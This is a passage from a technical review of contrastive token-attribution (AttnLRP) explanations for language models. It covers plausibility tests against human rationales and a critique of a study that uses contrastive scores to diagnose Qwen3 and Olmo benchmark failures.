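Yin and Neubig argued for contrastive explanations on the grounds that a language model, unlike a classifier, makes many distinctions at once. A test on five medical occupations can't refute that, because choosing among them doesn't require evidence that the next word is a noun, or that it is an occupation rather than a hobby. Eberle and colleagues themselves expect contrast to be more useful in text generation, and suggest that classifiers with hundreds of similar labels might also give different results.

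Their own correlations offer some support for this. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a separate output for each label, but T5 wrote the label as text, choosing from its full vocabulary. T5 had the lowest correlations on the biographies at every size. One likely reason is that evidence for an occupation of any kind raises all five labels above the rest of the vocabulary. That evidence appears in the ordinary map but cancels in the contrastive one. In a classifier with only five outputs, raising all five together does not help the prediction, so there is little such evidence to cancel.

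T5 differs from the other models in several ways, so this is only a hint. The contrastive maps also differed from the other maps without being more plausible. For the medium-sized T5, the two kinds of map correlated at only 0.48 but matched human judgment about equally well.

Sarti and colleagues came closer to a test of plausibility in generation. They used 250 English–French translations of film dialogue and 400 handcrafted ones, in which people had marked the words that settle an ambiguous pronoun or word choice. They gave various scoring methods the ambiguous word and checked whether the scores picked out the marked words in the surrounding text. Their contrastive gradient norms were among the most reliable methods, but they were mainly compared with attention weights, so the results don't show whether contrast made the gradients more plausible.

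There is also some evidence that people like contrastive explanations written by a model. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) prompted language models to explain how two possible answers differ. People judged these explanations highly relevant and helpful compared with those from earlier work, and models did better on two sets of commonsense questions when they could use the explanations.

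Paranjape and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on the contrast, by swapping the two answers in the explanation or replacing them with abstract placeholders. In many cases, the models' decisions changed as expected. But the model reads such an explanation before it answers, so the explanation can influence the answer, whereas a token-attribution map is computed afterwards and can only describe the model's choice.

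The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could show people the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" and ask one group to mark the words that explain "barking" and another to mark the words that explain "barking" rather than "crying". They could then compare both sets of marks with ordinary and contrastive saliency maps from the same model, keeping the size and sign of the scores. This would test contrastive explanations in the setting for which Yin and Neubig proposed them.

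### When a good map should disagree with people

Like the grammar rules, human rationales can point to evidence that the model doesn't use. In the biographies, no one marked gendered words as evidence of an occupation, but the models' maps often ranked them among the top five words, especially for nurses and surgeons, the two occupations with the greatest gender imbalance in the data. GPT-2's LRP maps contained the most such words, and Eberle and colleagues suggest this may be one reason GPT-2 agreed less with people.

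If GPT-2 did use "she" to identify nurses, a faithful map has to show it, even though this lowers the map's plausibility score. A method that left out "she" would match human judgment better but hide a bias that a user would want to know about.

Human rationales also depend on how researchers collect them. For the film reviews in one of the sentiment datasets, Eberle and colleagues had both marked words and eye-tracking records. The words that readers looked at longest agreed with the marked words at a kappa of only 0.31. The models' maps agreed with the marked words at 0.46 but with the eye-tracking records at 0.26. A map can look more or less plausible depending on which human record it is compared with.

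Sarti and colleagues' translations show the opposite problem, where the model reaches the right answer without the evidence that people marked. Given the surrounding sentences, their larger bilingual model chose the right pronoun in 83% of the film dialogues. In 58%, it was right only when it had those sentences. In the remaining 25%, it was also right without them, probably because it tends to default to masculine pronouns. A map that highlighted the annotated clue in one of those translations would look convincing, even though the model would have written the same pronoun without the clue.

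## Using contrastive scores to diagnose a model's errors

Contrastive explanations seem well suited to diagnosing a model's errors, because the foil can be the right answer. In April 2026, Tan and colleagues tested this idea on failures from four benchmarks. They used AttnLRP to divide the logit difference for each target–foil pair described earlier among the input tokens, then searched the resulting scores for the cause of the error. A token with a positive score supported the wrong word, and one with a negative score supported the right word.

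The failing models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The inputs averaged 54 tokens for IFEval, 116 for MATH, 169 for EvalPlus and 12,374 for the agent tasks in GAIA2.

### A forbidden comma and a misplaced "First"

In the Shakespearean itinerary, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a forbidden comma, and the foil was "and". The word "commas" in the prompt is the best evidence for "and", so it should have a negative score, but it doesn't in Qwen3-0.6B's map. When Tan and colleagues compared the same two tokens in Qwen3-4B, using the same text, "commas" had a clearly negative score. They conclude that the smaller model gave the word too little weight.

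However, the paper's appendix reports that AttnLRP gave "not allowed" and "commas" high importance in the same case. Both statements can be true if those scores were large and positive. The word "commas" would then have made a comma more likely, so the small model would not have overlooked it. This matters for fixing the prompt, because repeating an instruction may help if the model ignored it, but could make things worse if the word "commas" encourages commas.

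In the second case, the user wanted two names for a new tonic. Each answer had to include the keyword "brand", followed by the name in double angle brackets. The prompt's next sentence, which began with "First", told the model to repeat this request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly. According to Tan and colleagues, it should then have written an opening double angle bracket, "<<", but it wrote "First". The logit difference was 5.25, or odds of about 190 to 1 in favor of "First".

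The input map gives "First" a large positive score, and "<<" and "brackets" substantial negative ones. Tan and colleagues thought that this explained little, since the model had evidence for the right token and still strongly preferred the wrong one. So they turned to the attribution graph, which tracks the scores from layer to layer. The scores for "First" and "<<" initially grow at similar rates. At layer 16, the score for "<<" jumps in size from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtakes "First", because "<<" collects relevance from earlier words such as "brackets". After that, "First" makes large contributions to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" does so only at layers 22 and 24, and the contributions from "First" add up to more.

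The graph shows where each contribution arrived, but it doesn't explain why "First" had so much support. "First" is the word that comes straight after the request, so the model probably went on copying the prompt. We could test this by rewording the instruction to start with "Begin by repeating" and seeing whether the model then writes "Begin".

The choice of foil is also debatable. The request puts "brand" before the bracketed name, so on a strict reading the answer should start with "brand" rather than "<<". With "brand" as the foil, the word "brackets" might have mattered much less.

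### How many errors the maps explained

Tan and colleagues sorted the failures by whether the cause appeared in the input map, only in the graph, or in neither. When the cause appeared in either one, they also recorded whether relevant tokens had too little weight, irrelevant tokens had too much, or both.

The comma is an example of a relevant word that gets too little weight. A programming task illustrates the opposite error, in which an irrelevant token gets too much. The function had to list the even digits between two numbers, a and b, and one example in the prompt gave the larger number first. The loop therefore had to start from the smaller number, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote "(a" where "(min" would have been right. The map for Qwen3-0.6B gives a high score to an earlier "(a", which contributes much less in Qwen3-8B.

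The input map alone was enough to explain most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but many MATH failures remained unexplained even with the graph. Only explained failures were assigned a pattern, so we can roughly estimate the share of failures that were explained from the counts Tan and colleagues give for agreement between their two annotators. "Calibration" here means a discussion where the annotators agreed on what each category meant.

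| | IFEval | MATH | EvalPlus, before calibration | EvalPlus, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures labelled | 21 | 16 | 19 | 34 |
| Failures given a pattern | 18 | 5 | 12 | 24 |
| Share explained | 86% | 31% | 63% | 71% |
| Agreement on outcome | 71.4% | 50.0% | 47.4% | 88.2% |
| Agreement on pattern | 38.9% | 40.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |

These shares apply only to failures with a usable target and foil, which most failures lacked. Multiplying the shares by the yields reported earlier suggests that the method explained about 18% of all IFEval failures, 13% of MATH failures and 14% of EvalPlus failures. These numbers fit the abstract's claim of informative signals in "some failure cases" better than Tan and colleagues' claim on the project page of meaningful patterns in "the majority of cases".

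The graph may have added very little. According to an appendix, the input map did not explain 23 of the 57 failures from these three benchmarks, so it must have explained the other 34. Before calibration, the annotators assigned a pattern to 35. If both counts are right, the graph explained about one more failure, although the annotators may have moved others into that group later.

Tan and colleagues think the MATH errors need to be analysed at the level of individual neurons, because their graphs treat the whole hidden state at each position as a single unit. In one example, the model wrote 1.40 instead of 1.41 for 1.0175 to the power of 20, a calculation in which every digit affects the answer. A graph can show that the model used "1.0175" and "20", but the mistake is in how it calculated with them.

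In another MATH case, almost all the support for the wrong token came from the beginning-of-text marker and very little from the reasoning in the prompt. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias that suppressed the evidence. But this marker tends to get large scores anyway, so a high score for it may be weak evidence of what caused a particular error.

### What "too little weight" means

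Underweighting relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Overweighting irrelevant tokens was also common on EvalPlus and GAIA2, usually together with underweighting. A small check on IFEval tested whether it matters if the model writes out its reasoning first (its "thinking mode"). With thinking off, 70% of 20 failures showed only underweighting, 5% only overweighting and 25% both. With thinking on, 58% of 19 failures showed only underweighting, 10.5% only overweighting and 31.5% both.

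These labels are harder to assign than they sound. Suppose an instruction scores −1 and the rest of the prompt scores +3, so the wrong token wins by 2. An instruction score of −4 would have fixed the error, but so would a score below +1 for the rest of the prompt. To decide which score was at fault, we need to know how large each should be, and the only standard Tan and colleagues offer is the map of a larger model that got the token right.

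The annotators had trouble with this too. Before calibration, they agreed on the pattern for only 7 of 18 IFEval failures (39%). Two people who assigned labels at random, in the proportions 70%, 5% and 25%, would agree about 56% of the time (0.70² + 0.05² + 0.25²). The annotators may have used other proportions at that stage, but their agreement was clearly poor.

Agreement was much better after calibration, but Tan and colleagues report post-calibration figures only for EvalPlus. They give only pre-calibration figures for IFEval and MATH, and none for GAIA2, where the maps are over 12,000 tokens long. The EvalPlus samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals for agreement of 73% to 95% on the outcome and 64% to 93% on the pattern.

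The reported yields imply about 196 usable failures across the four benchmarks. EvalPlus accounts for 53 of these, which is exactly 19 plus 34, so the 34 cases labelled after calibration may all have been new. That would make the higher agreement more convincing, and it would mean that the 57 cases in the appendix were a first batch.

Outsiders can't check the labels because Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the code released with the study, includes the attribution tool and analysis notebooks but no prompts, model outputs or annotations.

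Tan and colleagues also tried to group the 23 harder failures automatically, using k-means on how the last position's score grew from layer to layer. The three resulting groups, of 13, 3 and 7 cases, had no relation to where the relevance came from. They concluded that graphs of this kind don't yet sort errors into types. They still suggest that the easier failures go wrong in the middle layers and the harder ones in the late layers, but their data don't support that comparison because they built no graphs for the easier failures.

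### Do larger models fix the error for the right reason?

Tan and colleagues next ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B, using the same text and token pairs. In most cases, the larger models preferred the foil, so the logit difference became negative. The researchers then added up the scores in each part of the input: the instruction ("not allowed to use any commas"), the request (the itinerary) and the answer so far.

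The instruction's total was clearly negative for the larger models but not for the 0.6B model, and the totals for the request and the answer so far also fell for the larger models. All three parts had negative totals in the failures that a larger model corrected, while the totals in the other failures were nearly the same for every model size. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models make "genuine improvements" instead of relying on spurious cues.

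Much of this follows from the arithmetic. LRP scores roughly add up to the quantity they explain:

z(t) − z(f) ≈ instruction + request + answer so far + special tokens

If a larger model prefers the correct token, the logit difference on the left side is negative, so the scores on the right side must also be negative overall. A negative total therefore mostly reflects that the model got the token right. The two sides don't match exactly because AttnLRP loses some relevance in the backward pass, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* explains, but they are close enough that a fall in the total can't count as separate evidence. Splitting the cases into corrected and uncorrected ones doesn't provide separate evidence either, because it sorts them by the sign of the logit difference.

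The new information is in how the total divides among the parts. The scores below are invented.

| | Instruction | Request | Answer so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Larger model A | −2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| Larger model B | 0.1 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Both larger models avoid the comma by the same margin. Model A does so because of the instruction, while Model B is less likely to put a comma there in the first place and would probably have left it out even if the user had allowed commas.

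The real models seem to be somewhere in between. The change in the instruction's total, from not negative to clearly negative, is some evidence that the larger models made better use of it. However, the request's total also turned negative, even though asking for a travel itinerary gives a model no reason to avoid commas. Tan and colleagues also rescaled the scores. If they did so by each map's largest score, as in their heatmaps, a total of −2 for one model isn't the same amount as −2 for another. A simpler test would be to delete the instruction and run both models again. If Qwen3-4B then writes the comma, the instruction had stopped it from doing so before.

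The choice of cases also favours the larger models. Qwen3-0.6B got every case wrong by more than 1 logit, and almost any other model, even one of the same size, would do better on average on cases chosen that way. Any foil from Qwen3-1.7B's top ten tokens is also bound to rank fairly high in that model. Running the small model on the larger models' failures would show how much of the effect comes from selection, and Tan and colleagues had already collected IFEval failures from all three sizes.

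They describe the total relevance as moving towards negative values as models grow, but in their example from a MATH problem it doesn't fall steadily. It is 0.69 for the 0.6B model, −1.29 for 1.7B, 0.17 for 4B and −0.04 for 8B. The three components they list for each model should by definition add up to these totals, but for the smallest model they add up to 0.22 instead of 0.69.

### Following an error through training

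The same method can compare checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in its training. Tan and colleagues used Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose developers publish its checkpoints. The model first learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

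They collected IFEval failures from step 1,000 of the fine-tuning stage and followed the same pairs of tokens through later checkpoints. The average logit difference fell steadily. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly in the request and the answer so far, and dropped noticeably again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. The instruction's total fell more gradually. DPO moved the scores for all three parts further towards the right token, and reinforcement learning had a smaller effect.

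Tan and colleagues give two reasons for that last result. Fine-tuning targeted instruction-following more directly than reinforcement learning did, and it came first, so it left fewer errors for reinforcement learning to correct.

They also point out that the drops in the scores line up with the drops in the logit difference, but this is almost unavoidable because the scores roughly add up to that difference. The large change straight after step 1,000 also needs caution, because they selected the failures at that checkpoint. If some of those errors were largely due to chance at that checkpoint, they would disappear at the next one regardless of what the model learned in between. The slower decline in the instruction's total is harder to explain this way, so it is probably the more interesting finding.

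Tan and colleagues propose using these curves to monitor training, but the logit difference alone gives most of the same information and needs no backward pass. The scores are worth computing to find out which part of the prompt caused the change. Following a second set of prompts that the model got right at step 1,000 would help show whether the instruction gains influence there too.

### Other applications

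*Failure by Interference* (2025) looks for errors at the finer level that the MATH cases seem to need. It studies language models that close brackets wrongly, and measures which attention heads and individual neurons raise the logit of the correct closing token above those of the wrong ones. Some components do this reliably in many contexts and others don't. Errors occur when the faulty components outweigh the reliable ones. This resembles the "First" case, where the right token had plenty of support but the wrong one had more. If this is common, weakening the support for the wrong token may work better than strengthening the support for the right one.

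*MIRROR* (2026) applies AttnLRP to a system for writing optimisation models. It compares relevance scores on one problem that the model got wrong by itself and right after the system added similar solved examples to the prompt. With the examples, AttnLRP gave more relevance to words such as "calories" and "protein" in the problem and to "linear programming" in the examples. The analysis apparently used no foil. It also covers only one problem, chosen because the examples had helped, so it can't show that the shift in relevance caused the improvement.

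Contrastive scores can also reveal a bias in a model's choices when no single choice is a mistake. In an exploratory study, Hackenbuchner and colleagues gave a translation model English sentences that leave a person's gender open, so either gender was acceptable in the translation. The words that influenced the model's choice of gender overlapped noticeably with the words that people associated with gender.

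*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) applies the method from *The Unheard Alternative* to a similar question about speech translation. As an added safeguard, it analyses only the recordings where masking the highlighted parts changes the gender in the translation. That change is direct evidence that the highlighted sound mattered.

The safeguard has a drawback, though, because it excludes recordings in which masking doesn't change the form. *The Unheard Alternative* reports that masking always leaves some forms unchanged, and that the rate of change differs between feminine and masculine forms. This difference may arise because the models default to the masculine. A masculine form could then remain even after the evidence for it is masked, and the recording would be excluded. If researchers applied this rule to text, errors that come from a strong default would be underrepresented in the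 same way.

### Diagnosing a particular error

The method is most likely to help when a model breaks an explicit rule in a short prompt, the mistake begins at one identifiable token, and a correct token is among the model's top few choices. Most of the IFEval failures that survived the selection meet these conditions. For arithmetic errors, the input tokens will probably reveal little. Very long prompts are also a problem. In 60 failures from all four benchmarks, the ten highest-scoring ordinary tokens held only about 52% of the total score on average, so reading only those ten would miss about half of it.

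It is worth changing the words the map highlights and running the model again. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues) shows why LRP scores are not a substitute for this. It compares the scores with the effect of leaving out one input at a time, and traces much of the disagreement to two of AttnLRP's rules. One of these rules passes relevance through the softmax that produces attention weights. Skipping that step, as CP-LRP does, brought the scores closer to the measured effects, especially in the middle and later layers.

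The other is the rule for multiplication, which gives each of two factors half of the relevance. Suppose a network multiplies three numbers, a, b and c, and the product has a relevance of 8. If the code first multiplies a by b, c receives 4 and the other two receive 2 each. If it first multiplies b by c, a receives 4. The network computes the same product either way, but the explanation changes. You et al. prove that this happens in a simplified type of attention layer and confirm it by experiment.

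A good test for the forbidden comma would be to replace "commas" with "hyphens". The sentence stays natural but no longer mentions commas. Suppose the logit difference between the comma and "and" is 2.0 with the original prompt. The table gives three possible results, again with invented numbers.

| Logit difference with "hyphens" | What "commas" was doing | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | nothing | make the instruction more prominent |
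| 3.5 | holding the comma back, but too weakly | strengthen the instruction |
| 0.5 | making the comma more likely | rephrase the instruction without the word |

Tan and colleagues would describe all three as underweighting, since the model still prefers the comma in each. The test distinguishes them and doesn't depend on LRP.

Masking the words that support an error should do more than knock the wrong token out of first place. The logit difference should fall by more than it does when the same number of random words are masked, and the foil should rise, rather than a third token that is equally wrong. The model should also be able to continue from there to a correct answer. Tan and colleagues found that masking about two tokens was enough to displace the wrong token. They suggest that users could improve their prompts by rewriting the highest-scoring words, but they didn't test any rewritten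 prompts. In the tonic example, the word to rewrite would be "First", which is easy to replace, but in other prompts the highest-scoring word may be one that the user needs.

A successful edit shows what affected one output. Finding out whether a model generally neglects an instruction requires testing the edit on many requests, including some where the model normally obeys. Using the scores in training would also be premature. Tan and colleagues propose using them in DPO to give more weight to the tokens that cause a failure, but they haven't tried it. If the scores were used this way, a wrong diagnosis would change the model itself.

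Some errors have no decisive token. A model may leave out a condition early in a proof, draw several reasonable-looking conclusions from what remains, and not write anything plainly false until a page later. A contrastive map at that point would probably highlight the preceding lines, correctly, because they support the false statement. In such cases, it makes more sense to correct one earlier step at a time and let the model continue from there. The earliest correction that changes the final answer shows where to look, and if the original and corrected versions of that step first differ at a single token, that token is a better place to apply the contrast.
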